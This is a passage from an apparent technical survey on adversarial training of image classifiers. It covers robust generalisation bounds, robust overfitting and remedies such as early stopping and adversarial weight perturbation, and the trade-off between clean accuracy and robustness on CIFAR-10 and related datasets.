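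The loss can be any loss between 0 and 1, including the worst-case loss. Let $P$ be Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ around the initial weights $w_0$, and $Q$ the same noise around the trained weights $w$. The divergence is $\|w-w_0\|_2^2/(2s^2)$. If training has moved the weights by a distance of 10 and $n=50{,}000$, the bound on the gap is about 0.45 for $s=0.05$ and 2.2 for $s=0.01$. The bound is therefore useful only if the weights tolerate a lot of noise.

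A guarantee for the trained network itself requires that the noise not change the network's decision at any point of the perturbation set. In a ReLU network, the effect of weight noise can grow with the size of the input and with the product of the layers' spectral norms, where a layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If each of 19 layers has a spectral norm of 2, the product is 524,288. The attack matters much less, since it raises the largest possible $\ell_2$ norm of the CIFAR-10 images described above by only 6%, from 27.7 to 29.5.

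Neyshabur and colleagues derived such a bound for ordinary training. Xiao and colleagues report that they and Farnia's group both later extended it to adversarial attacks. Other researchers derive bounds from the stability of the training algorithm, so the bounds need not cover every possible network.

### From the bounds to penalties

A norm that appears in the bound is a natural choice of penalty during training. For linear classifiers, Yin and colleagues penalise the $\ell_1$ norm. For networks with one hidden layer, they prove a bound that replaces the worst-case loss with a certified loss. If $b_1$ limits the sum of the absolute first-layer weights and $b_2$ limits a norm of the second layer, the attack adds $2\varepsilon b_1b_2/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ to this bound, a term with no explicit factor for the input dimension.

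Farnia and colleagues instead normalise the spectral norms, which limits how far each layer can amplify a perturbation. The Frobenius norms in the bound for deep networks lead to ordinary weight decay, because the geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean:

$$\prod_{j=1}^{l}\|W_j\|_F\le\Big(\frac1l\sum_{j=1}^{l}\|W_j\|_F^2\Big)^{l/2}.$$

Lowering the sum of squared weights lowers an upper bound on the product. These penalties target the gap, but the robust risk on new data is the training risk plus the gap. A network that predicts the same class for every image has almost no gap, but its robust risk on new data is high because its training risk is high.

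### When robust learning needs more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a case in which the additional examples are necessary, which upper bounds can't establish. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is $y\theta$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates. The learner does not know the vector $\theta$, whose length is $\sqrt d$.

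Averaging the products $y_ix_i$ over the training examples gives an estimate of $\theta$ that can serve as the weights of a linear classifier. Let $d$ be one million, let every coordinate of $\theta$ be 1, and let $\sigma=20.7$. The error rates of this classifier are approximately:

| Training examples | Natural risk | Robust risk at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 0% | 66% |
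| 15 | 0% | 12% |
| 20 | 0% | 0.6% |

With one example, each weight is almost pure noise, with an average absolute value of 16.5. On a new input, this noise largely cancels across the million coordinates, and the expected margin is one million. But the attacker can choose the sign of each change based on the sign of the corresponding weight, so the noise adds up. The attack lowers the margin by $0.2\times16.5$ million, or 3.3 million. If the weights were exactly $\theta$, the attack would lower the margin by only 0.2 million.

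Schmidt and colleagues prove that, if $\sigma$ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$, one example is enough for a natural risk of 1%. For a robust risk of 1%, a number of examples proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ is enough, as long as $\varepsilon$ is neither too small nor above 1/4. They also prove that, if $\theta$ has a Gaussian distribution, no algorithm can learn a classifier from fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\ln d$ examples whose robust risk is much better than guessing.

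The proof of this lower bound constructs one perturbation for each class. Given the training data, the learner's best estimate of the positive class has some mean $\bar z$, and that of the negative class has mean $-\bar z$. If no coordinate of $\bar z$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, the attacker can shift both means to zero, which leaves the learner with no information to distinguish the classes. However, the result concerns very high dimensions. With the values of $d$, $\sigma$ and $\varepsilon$ in the table, the inequality does not rule out learning from a single example, so the figure of 20 examples applies to the averaging method and is not a proven minimum.

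The need for more data also depends on the distribution. In a second example, every coordinate is either $-1$ or $+1$. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust than to be accurate on unperturbed inputs. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of the two values needs no extra examples, because rounding removes any perturbation smaller than 1. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robustness on that dataset, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Bounds that depend only on norms and radii do not capture this difference between distributions.

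In experiments with training sets of different sizes, Schmidt and colleagues found that networks consistently needed more images to reach a given robust accuracy than to reach the same natural accuracy. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, natural accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

### A robust gap of 58.9 points

Xiao and colleagues trained VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with and without PGD, and measured both gaps for each network. They used 40 PGD steps to measure the robust risk.

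| Training | Risk | Training images | Test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Natural | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 points |
| Standard | Robust | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Adversarial | Natural | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 points |
| Adversarial | Robust | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 points |

The standard network has no robust gap because it misclassifies every attacked image in both the training and test sets. The adversarially trained network fits its attacked training images almost perfectly but misclassifies well over half of the attacked test images.

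Across 88 networks, Xiao and colleagues found that adversarial training consistently produced a larger product of weight norms relative to the margin. They attribute the rise in the natural gap from 10 to 26 points to this difference. They suspect that training arrives at larger weights because networks with small weights cannot fit attacked training images. The correlation is consistent with the bound, but the harder task of fitting attacked images could cause both the larger weights and the larger gap.

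Xiao and colleagues give a weaker explanation for the remaining difference, between gaps of 26 and 59 points in the same network. They compare the constant in an older bound without an attacker, which is proportional to $B\sqrt l$, with the constant in their own bound, which is proportional to $(B+\varepsilon)h\sqrt{l\ln l}$, where $h$ is the largest layer width. Their constant is far larger, mostly because their method of proof introduces the factor $h$. Even at $\varepsilon=0$, where both formulas bound the same quantity, theirs is larger by a factor of $h\sqrt{\ln l}$. If the same proof is used for both cases, the radius $\varepsilon$ increases the constant by about 3%. Margins are smaller on attacked images than on clean ones, which could explain more of the difference, but they do not separate this effect.

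They also varied the weight decay. Raising it reduced the weight norms and the gap but increased the training error. The gap was smallest with weight decay between 0.003 and 0.007, but from 0.006 the margins were negative because the networks no longer fitted the training data. At 0.009, the networks misclassified 90% of both training and test images, no better than guessing among ten classes. The smallest product of weight norms they observed in an adversarially trained network was about three times that of standard training.

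### Which measures track the gap across many networks?

When only a few networks are compared, a measure can easily look predictive by chance. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. They varied eight settings, including architecture, training method, number of PGD steps, additional data and early stopping. The robust gaps ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points. Some networks classified every attacked training image correctly, but none exceeded 65% accuracy on attacked test images.

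They computed each measure on the training images, ranked the networks by it, and compared that ranking with the ranking by robust gap. Their statistic, Kendall's rank correlation, is the share of network pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A correlation of 0.79 means the rankings agree on about 90% of pairs, and a correlation of 0.10 means they agree on 55%.

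The table gives the correlation over all networks, the average within each architecture, and the average among networks with a similar loss on attacked training images.

| Measure | All networks | Same architecture | Similar attacked training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on attacked training images | −0.78 | −0.78 | −0.12 |
| PAC-Bayes measure, attacked images | 0.59 | 0.59 | −0.19 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
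| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.13 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Distance from the initial weights | 0.18 | 0.32 | −0.11 |
| Norm of the input gradient | −0.42 | −0.42 | −0.35 |

The PAC-Bayes measure reflects how much noise a network tolerates in its weights. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path through the network and adds up these products over all paths.

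Within one architecture, a larger product of Frobenius norms goes with a larger gap between training and test robustness, as the theory predicts. Mixing architectures can hide this relationship. The logarithm of the product lies between about 50 and 100 for ResNet-18 and between 140 and 200 for the larger WideResNet-28-10, so a comparison between them mainly reflects their difference in size. The product of spectral norms did not predict the gap in any comparison.

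The loss on attacked training images correlates most strongly with the gap, but this follows partly from how the gap is defined. If a network fits few of the attacked training images, its robustness cannot fall much further on test images. Networks with standard training are an extreme case, with a robust gap of zero. Kim and colleagues conclude that lowering the attacked loss too far harms robust generalisation, and the networks that were most robust on test images did have intermediate losses, between 0.5 and 1.0. But the correlation does not show that a larger training loss makes a network more robust.

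Comparing only networks with similar attacked losses (last column) removes most of this effect, and the measures that come from the theory lose most of their correlation with the gap. The correlation for the PAC-Bayes measure changes sign, which suggests that the measure had mainly separated robust networks from non-robust ones. The path norm keeps a moderate correlation. The norm of the input gradient has the strongest correlation, but with an unexpected sign, because networks with larger gradients had smaller gaps. The TRADES penalty behaves like the training loss. Networks with a smaller divergence between clean and attacked outputs on training images had larger gaps overall, with a correlation of −0.45, but this weakens to −0.09 among networks with similar attacked losses.

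Other measures predicted the gap only in particular settings. Boundary thickness extends the margin, and other researchers had proposed it as a predictor. It correlated strongly with the gap among networks trained with PGD adversarial training, but the correlation was −0.02 when networks trained with TRADES, MART and standard training were included. Most measures of flatness, which describe how quickly the loss rises when the weights change, were also poor predictors.

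Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on more than 100 models from RobustBench, covering CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The training loss and the input gradient remained useful on all three datasets. The product of Frobenius norms had a correlation of only 0.12 within architectures on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.40. The main study measured robustness with ten PGD steps because AutoAttack would have taken too much computation. Gradient masking may therefore have distorted some of the gaps.

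### What more data and larger networks achieve

If the norms and margins stay the same, every bound above falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so training on five times as many images should reduce the bound by 55%. Xiao and colleagues trained VGG-16 networks on between 10,000 and 50,000 images from CIFAR-100. The natural test risk of the standard networks fell from 74% to 37%, close to the predicted rate, but the robust test risk of the adversarially trained networks fell only from 88% to 81%. This comparison is rough, because weight norms can change with the sample size and the test risk equals the gap only if the training error is zero.

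Additional images can help even without labels, since the TRADES penalty doesn't use labels and another model can supply approximate ones for the classification loss. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, 500,000 additional images lowered ARoW's robust risk on CIFAR-10 from 44.9% to 39.1%. These images made the training set eleven times as large, so the risk would have fallen to 13.5% if all of it had followed the $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

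One reason for the difference is that the bounds limit only the gap between training and test risk, and the training risk need not stay at zero. The adversarially trained ResNets of 2018 had nearly 100% robust accuracy on training images and 47% on test images. Xiao and colleagues report about 80% and 60% for more recent methods. The gap has therefore shrunk from about 53 points to 20, while test accuracy has risen by only 13. About half of the remaining robust test risk is now training risk, which generalisation bounds do not limit.

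Larger networks also help, which the bound for deep networks does not predict, because it grows with the square root of the number of weights even when the norms are fixed. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, moving from a ResNet-18 to the much larger WideResNet-28-10 raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about four points for both PGD adversarial training and TRADES. Among the 1,344 networks of Kim and colleagues, the number of parameters had almost no correlation with the robust gap, but among networks with similar training losses under attack the correlation was −0.23, so larger networks tended to have slightly smaller gaps.

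RobustBench now also includes transformers and networks trained on synthetic images from diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. The leading CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 collection reaches 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, 31 points more than the network of Mądry and colleagues. Data, architecture and training method all changed, so the difference does not measure the effect of any one of them. A bound above $10^9$ is compatible with both results, and would also be compatible with no improvement.

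## Why does robustness on test data fall as training continues?

The robust risk on test data often reaches its lowest value partway through adversarial training and then rises, while the robust risk on the training data keeps falling. Researchers call this robust overfitting. It is different from catastrophic overfitting, which occurs in single-step training.

### The error curve after the first learning-rate cut

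Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and recorded the robust test error throughout training. They trained with PGD at a radius of 8/255 and cut the learning rate after 100 and 150 epochs. The error under ten-step PGD fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. In ordinary training, by contrast, the test error usually keeps improving even after the network fits its training data perfectly.

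They found the same pattern on four datasets and under two attack norms:

| Dataset | Attack | Lowest robust test error | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The last column averages the final five epochs. For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training a published network, and its final error fluctuated by about nine points.

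Robust test error drops and then rises after the learning rate is cut, so they also tried smoother schedules. The error curves were smoother but showed the same rise, and none of these schedules reached as low an error as the sudden cut.

### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means using the network saved at the best epoch. With the architecture and 20-step PGD attack that Zhang and colleagues used for TRADES, early-stopped PGD adversarial training had a robust test error of 42.3%, compared with the 43.4% reported for TRADES. TRADES also depends on early stopping. When Rice and colleagues trained it to the end, its robust test error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%.

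They conclude that early stopping can match virtually all the gains over PGD adversarial training reported for newer algorithms. This explains much of the nine-point gap between the original network of Mądry and colleagues and the TRADES network. The original network's accuracy under attack, about 47%, is close to what PGD training reaches when it runs too long.

Choosing the epoch with the lowest test error uses the test images for tuning, so Rice and colleagues also held out 1,000 training images to decide when to stop. Stopping this way gave a ResNet-18 a robust test error of 46.9%, only 0.2 points above the lowest value in the whole run. Explicit regularisation did worse when training ran to the end. The best $\ell_2$ penalty gave 55.2%, and two forms of data augmentation, which cut patches out of images or blend pairs of images, gave about 49%.

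### Why a bound on the model class misses the change

The Rademacher bounds add a complexity term to the training loss. This term depends on the set of functions that the network can represent, which is the same at epoch 100 and epoch 200, so the term does not change between them.

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, report results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. At its best epoch, the 103rd, the network correctly classified about 60% of attacked training images and 53% of attacked test images. At epoch 200, the figures were 84% and 43%. A bound of the form "training error plus a constant" would have fallen by 24 points over this period, while the actual test error rose by about 10.

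A bound that contains the norms of the trained weights can change during training, but its dependence on network size is also a problem. Rice and colleagues found that longer training raised the robust test error at every network width they tried, while very wide networks had lower robust test errors both at their best epoch and at the end of training. Longer training and extra neurons both let a network fit its training data more closely, but they had opposite effects on robustness, so an explanation of robust overfitting has to involve the training process.

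### Algorithmic stability

Algorithmic stability measures how much the trained model changes when we replace one training example. Let $\theta_S$ be the weights that an algorithm produces from the sample $S$, and let $h(\theta,z)$ be the loss on an example $z$. The algorithm is uniformly stable with constant $s$ if, for every two samples $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example and for every $z$,

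$$\mathbb E\big[h(\theta_S,z)-h(\theta_{S'},z)\big]\le s,$$

where the average is over the algorithm's own randomness. The expected gap between test loss and training loss is then at most $s$.

We can see why by replacing a training example $z_i$ with a new example $z'$ and training again. Because all examples come from the same distribution, the second model's expected loss on $z'$ equals the first model's expected loss on $z_i$. The expected gap is therefore the expected difference between the loss on $z'$ of the first model, which did not train on it, and that of the second, which did. Stability limits this difference to $s$.

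Hardt and colleagues bounded $s$ for ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a convex, smooth loss. They compared two runs of the algorithm, one on each sample, with the same initial weights, the same order and one example per step. When both runs draw the same example, a small enough step never moves the two sets of weights further apart. They draw the differing example with probability $1/n$, and the distance then grows by at most $2\alpha L$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $L$ is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the weights. After $T$ steps the expected distance is at most $2\alpha LT/n$, and the gap is at most $L$ times that. With $L=1$, $\alpha=0.01$ and one pass through 50,000 examples, the bound on the gap is 0.02.

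### What the attack adds

In adversarial training, the weights of two runs can move apart even when both runs draw the same example. With squared loss, a single weight $w$, the example $x=1$, $y=1$ and an attack radius of 0.1, the worst-case loss is $(|1-w|+0.1|w|)^2$. As $w$ passes 1, the best attack switches from lowering $x$ to raising it, and the slope of the loss jumps from −0.18 to 0.22.

Suppose the two runs have reached weights 0.999 and 1.001. With a step size of 0.05, they move to about 1.008 and 0.990, so the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.018. Without an attacker, the same step would have reduced the distance to 0.0018.

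*On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2021) identified this loss of smoothness as the main reason for poor stability. In linear regression, an $\ell_2$ attack creates kinks only where the weights are all zero or the prediction is exact. An $\ell_\infty$ attack also creates one wherever any weight is zero, because the $\ell_1$ norm has a kink there.

They constructed a convex loss that is smooth without an attacker, but with one, the distance between the two runs grows at least in proportion to $\alpha\sqrt T$ once $T$ exceeds $n$. Balancing their bound against the need to train for long enough would require $n^2$ steps of size $n^{-3/2}$. For 50,000 examples, that means 50,000 passes through the data with a step size of about $9\times10^{-8}$, which they call impractical. They propose adding noise to the weights and inputs during training, so that training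 rarely lands near a kink.

Their upper bound does not depend on the radius, so it stays just as large when the attack almost vanishes. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, removed this defect. Each of the two networks has its own worst input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so the two inputs are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. Let $L_z$ limit how fast the gradient in the weights changes as the input moves. The two gradients can then differ by an additional $2L_z\varepsilon$, however close the weights are. This can happen at every step, whereas the runs draw the differing example only once in $n$ steps on average. For a convex loss, the result is

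$$\text{expected gap}\;\le\;2L\,\alpha T\Big(L_z\varepsilon+\frac Ln\Big).$$

With $L=L_z=1$ and $\varepsilon=8/255$, the attack adds about 31 to the earlier bound of 0.02. These constants are only illustrative, but they show that the first term can be far larger than the rest of the bound.

The bound also suggests when to stop. Longer training reduces the optimisation error, which Xiao and colleagues bound by $D^2/(\alpha T)$ plus a constant, where $D$ is the distance from the initial weights to the best ones. Adding the two bounds and minimising over $T$ gives

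$$T^*=\frac{D}{\alpha\sqrt{2LL_z\varepsilon+2L^2/n}} .$$

With the same constants, this stopping time is about 40 times shorter than it would be without an attacker. Nobody knows $D$ or the other constants for a real network, so Xiao and colleagues also recommend using a validation set.

### How well the stability bound fits the curves

The derivation assumes that the clean loss is smooth in both the weights and the inputs, and convex in the weights. ReLU networks violate the smoothness assumption, and no deep network satisfies the convexity assumption. Xiao and colleagues prove a version without convexity, but it requires a step size that shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) tested the convex case with logistic regression on 100 artificial examples divided among ten cooperating computers. The robust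 gap grew with both the radius and the number of steps, consistent with the bound.

Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 at a constant learning rate of 0.01 with radii from 2 to 10 levels. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, robust test accuracy fell faster at larger radii. The fall was roughly proportional to $T$ at the smallest radius and closer to $\sqrt T$ at large ones. They relate these rates to their upper bound and to a lower bound of order $\varepsilon\sqrt T$. However, the lower bound concerns the distance between two sets of weights in a constructed example. This distance does not imply a gap in accuracy, since doubling all the weights of a linear classifier moves them far without changing any prediction.

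The theory fits the usual learning-rate schedule less well. When the step size varies, the sum of all step sizes replaces $\alpha T$. In Wu and colleagues' run, the learning rate was 0.1 for 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50, so the bound reaches 95% of its final value by epoch 100. The measured gap was about 7 points at epoch 103 and later grew to 41. This does not contradict the bound, because the gap can be smaller than an upper bound, but the bound cannot explain why overfitting begins when the steps become smaller.

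The attack term also has no factor of $1/n$, so more data would not reduce it. Yet when Rice and colleagues trained with 500,000 additional images, the steady rise in test error largely disappeared, although the error still fluctuated strongly between epochs.

Later analyses change the assumptions. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) averages over samples instead of taking the worst one, so its bound depends on the data distribution. *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* drops the usual assumptions about the adversarial loss and attributes robust overfitting to the sign function in PGD. When a gradient coordinate is near zero, a tiny change can flip its sign and reverse the attack's step in that coordinate. The sign function can hardly be the only cause, because Rice and colleagues also found robust overfitting under $\ell_2$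 attacks, for which PGD normally uses the rescaled gradient instead of its signs.

Some evidence from outside this theory suggests that the maximum matters. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models. Training on random perturbations gave smaller generalisation errors than adversarial training, but less robustness to attacks. Random perturbations are also easier to fit, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of non-smoothness.

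### Flat minima

In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) measured flatness by how much the loss on attacked inputs rises under random and worst-case changes to the weights. Flatness fell markedly during robust overfitting, so early stopping selects a flatter minimum. More robust variants of adversarial training also reached flatter minima.

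Measures of how flat the loss is must not depend on the scale of the weights. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves every output unchanged, but a weight change of fixed size then has a different effect. Stutz and colleagues designed their measures to avoid this problem. Wu and colleagues point out that earlier studies underestimated the loss because they generated adversarial inputs only for the original network and reused them after changing its weights. They ran a new attack after every weight change and found that the loss landscape stayed flat until the best epoch and became sharper afterwards.

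### Adversarial weight perturbation

Wu and colleagues turned this observation into a training method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). With $\rho(w)$ for the average worst-case loss at weights $w$, it minimises

$$\min_w\;\max_{v}\;\rho(w+v),\qquad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|\ \text{ for every layer } l .$$

Each training step has three parts:

1. PGD attacks the inputs of the batch.
2. A gradient step moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the whole batch, by a fraction $\gamma$ of each layer's norm, typically 0.5% or 1%.
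3. The algorithm computes the gradient at the perturbed weights, updates them and then subtracts the perturbation again.

This takes about 8% more time than ordinary PGD adversarial training. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Dataset | PGD training, best epoch | PGD training, last epoch | With AWP, best epoch | With AWP, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
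| SVHN | 53.36% | 44.49% | 59.12% | 55.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.79% | 44.44% | 55.39% | 54.73% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.22% | 20.82% | 30.71% | 30.28% |

AWP nearly eliminates the decline on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It also improves robustness at the best epoch, which early stopping cannot do. Under AutoAttack, AWP raised the accuracy of a WideResNet from 52.60% to 54.04% for PGD training and from 53.08% to 56.17% for TRADES.

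Wu and colleagues motivate the method with a PAC-Bayes bound. For random Gaussian noise $u$ in the weights, the expected robust risk on new data is at most

$$\rho(w)+\big\{\mathbb E_u[\rho(w+u)]-\rho(w)\big\}+\text{a term for the information in the weights},$$

where $\rho$ now counts errors. The middle term measures flatness under random noise, and AWP minimises a worst-case version of it.

The bound does not explain the method's success, for two reasons. First, it is uninformative for a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights. If the random noise is as small as AWP's perturbation, 0.5% of the weights' norm, the last term is about 1,500 for 50,000 images. Second, training with random noise would reduce the middle term directly, but in experiments, noise of up to 30% of the weights' norm had almost no effect on test robustness, and noise of 60% or more reduced it.

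A flat loss does not guarantee high test robustness either. Among the methods Wu and colleagues compared, early-stopped PGD training had the flattest loss and the smallest gap between training and test robustness, but not the highest test robustness, because it fitted the training data less well. Increasing $\gamma$ to 2% also made the loss flatter and the network less robust. A correlation within one training run may not carry over to networks trained in different ways, since most measures of flatness did poorly in the large comparison by Kim and colleagues.

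### Averaging the weights

Xiao and colleagues prove that averaging the weights over a training run of $T$ steps halves their stability bound. If two runs are at most $ct$ apart after $t$ steps, their averages are at most about $cT/2$ apart, which is the mean of $ct$ over the run. Averaging does not change their bound on the optimisation error.

This argument fits the gain from weight averaging that Yang and colleagues measured for PGD adversarial training, but not the drop they measured for MART, because it applies equally to both methods. Another explanation is that averaged weights lie in a flatter region of the loss surface.

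### Ambiguous labels and shared features

Two other explanations concern what the network learns late in training. Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to label noise. Training assigns every attacked image the label of its original with a probability of 1. If an attack makes a cat look partly like a dog, a probability of 0.7 for "cat" might be more appropriate. A network that predicts 0.7 still has a cross-entropy of 0.36 on the image, and training can remove this loss only by making the network overconfident. Late in training, the network therefore memorises labels that are too certain, and its predictions for new images get worse.

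*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) proposes that the network discards features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, distinguish cars and trucks from the eight other CIFAR-10 classes, but they also raise the score for "truck" on a picture of a car, which adds to the loss. Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels and more on features found only in cars, which makes the network easier to fool.

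To measure this, they list how much each feature in the last hidden layer contributes to the score of a class, average these lists over attacked test images of the class, and compute the cosine similarity between the averages for different classes. Suppose the features are wheels, car roof and cargo bed. With contributions of $(2,1,0)$ for cars and $(2,0,1)$ for trucks, the similarity is 0.8. If the contributions change to $(0.5,2,0)$ and $(0.5,0,2)$, the similarity falls to about 0.06.

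In a CIFAR-10 network, the summed similarity rose until epoch 108, when the network was most robust, and had dropped considerably by epoch 200. When a teacher network supplied soft labels, which divide the probability among several classes, the best and last epochs hardly differed. Wei and colleagues also show images that only the earlier network classified correctly under attack. To classify a picture of a car, it used the whole vehicle, including the wheels, while the final network relied mainly on the roof.

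These observations are consistent with the proposal but do not establish the direction of causation. A network tends to separate the classes more as it becomes more confident on its training images, whatever causes the loss of robustness. The pictures illustrate the mechanism, but they come from images on which the final network failed.

### Experiments that could separate the accounts

The existing evidence does not distinguish well between these accounts because they make many of the same predictions. All are compatible with worse overfitting at larger radii and with a benefit from early stopping. Soft labels should help whether they correct overconfident targets or preserve shared features.

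Training on only two classes could test whether the loss of shared features is the main cause of robust overfitting. A feature that both classes share does not help tell them apart, so losing it cannot reduce robustness. If robust overfitting were still as large as usual, that would be evidence against this explanation, though ambiguous labels and unstable training could still cause the overfitting.

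Another test would keep the teacher's probability for the true class and shuffle the remaining probabilities among the wrong classes. The labels would be just as soft, but they would no longer indicate that cars resemble trucks. If overfitting still disappeared, the resemblance between classes would not be needed to explain why soft labels help.

Stability can be measured directly by training pairs of networks with the same initial weights and data order, but with a few training images replaced for one network in each pair. If instability drives the decline, the two networks' losses on the replaced images should diverge fastest after the learning-rate cut. The comparison would also need pairs trained without an attack, since small differences can grow in any deep network.

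AWP keeps the fully certain labels yet removes most of the decline, so these labels are not enough on their own to cause robust overfitting. They may still be part of the cause if AWP works by making them harder to memorise. Comparing networks trained with and without AWP at the same loss on attacked training images would show whether flatness does more than stop the network from fitting those images too closely.

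## Why does adversarial training cost accuracy, and when does it reduce robustness too?

Early stopping limits robust overfitting, but an adversarially trained network still classifies fewer clean images correctly than an ordinary one. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, measured this cost with a ResNet on CIFAR-10:

| Radius in training and testing | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
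|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.20% | n/a |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% |

Mixing clean images into every training batch helped only partly. At 8/255 it raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%.

The inequality between a bound and the robust risk cannot explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy. An upper bound on the robust risk is also an upper bound on the natural risk, so a bound near zero would guarantee high accuracy. But the network in the last row has a robust risk of at least 58%, so any valid upper bound is also at least 58% and does not rule out a natural risk that high. Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training would still lower accuracy with unlimited data.

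### A cost that more data would not remove

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution in which adversarial training would still reduce accuracy. The two labels are equally likely. The first feature is $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the label with probability 0.95. Each of the $d$ other features is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and its mean is $\eta$ for positive examples and $-\eta$ for negative ones.

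Let $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.04$. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all of them has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99.99% of the time. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with $\varepsilon=2\eta=0.08$ can shift the mean of every weak feature to that of the other class, which makes the average almost always wrong but hardly changes the first feature.

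Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with natural risk $\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most $19\,\delta$ in this setting. The bound comes from inputs whose first feature is $+1$ and whose weak features follow the negative class. Among clean inputs, these are negative examples with a misleading first feature, and they make up 2.5% of the data. After the attack, they are positive examples with a correct first feature, and they make up 47.5%. A classifier that labels them all positive therefore gains 47.5 points of robust accuracy and loses 2.5 points of natural accuracy, a ratio of 19 to 1. No other kind of input gives a better ratio. A classifier with 99% natural accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the first feature has 95% natural and robust accuracy.

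In this example, an upper bound on the robust risk does predict the loss of accuracy. The worst-case margin of a linear classifier is its ordinary margin minus the penalty $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Each unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.04 to the average margin but increases the penalty by 0.08, so adversarial training sets these weights to zero. The bound, which is the worst-case hinge loss, is 0.11 for the best classifier that uses only the first feature, and that classifier's robust risk is 0.05. For any classifier that averages the weak features, the bound is above 1 and the robust risk is nearly 1. Minimising the bound therefore selects the more robust but less accurate classifier.

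In this construction, as in the striped example behind TRADES, the attack can change which label is more likely, which violates the usual assumption that perturbations preserve the label. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks may rely on fragile features even when a perfect robust classifier exists, and would then lose accuracy when robust training stops them from using those features.

### A cost that comes from too little data

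Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, consider perturbations that leave the best prediction unchanged, so one predictor can be both accurate and robust. On CIFAR-10, clean test accuracy was 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Yet both networks classified every training image correctly, and the adversarially trained network did so even under attack. The network is therefore flexible enough to be accurate and robust on the training images, and adversarial training lowers accuracy only on new ones.

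Their regression example shows that a shortage of data alone can cause this. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and the rest lie a distance $\varepsilon<1/2$ above or below a whole number. The target is the nearest whole number plus noise, so the true function is a staircase whose value does not change when an input moves from a whole number by $\varepsilon$. Both learners minimise squared loss plus a penalty on complicated functions.

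The staircase matches a straight line at the whole numbers. Ordinary training finds this line from a few examples, and the line is right for almost all inputs. Adversarial training has to fit a flat step around every training input. Suppose the training inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the test input is 4. The line correctly predicts 4, while a function that is flat around 3 and stays flat beyond it predicts 3.

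Adversarial training had higher test error than standard training with 40 examples, but lower error with 25,000, when the sample included every whole number. Poor optimisation cannot explain the higher error, because the problem is convex. When Raghunathan and colleagues made the target constant, so that the robust function was also the simplest one, adversarial training did better at every sample size. The harm therefore requires both scarce data and a robust function more complicated than the non-robust alternative.

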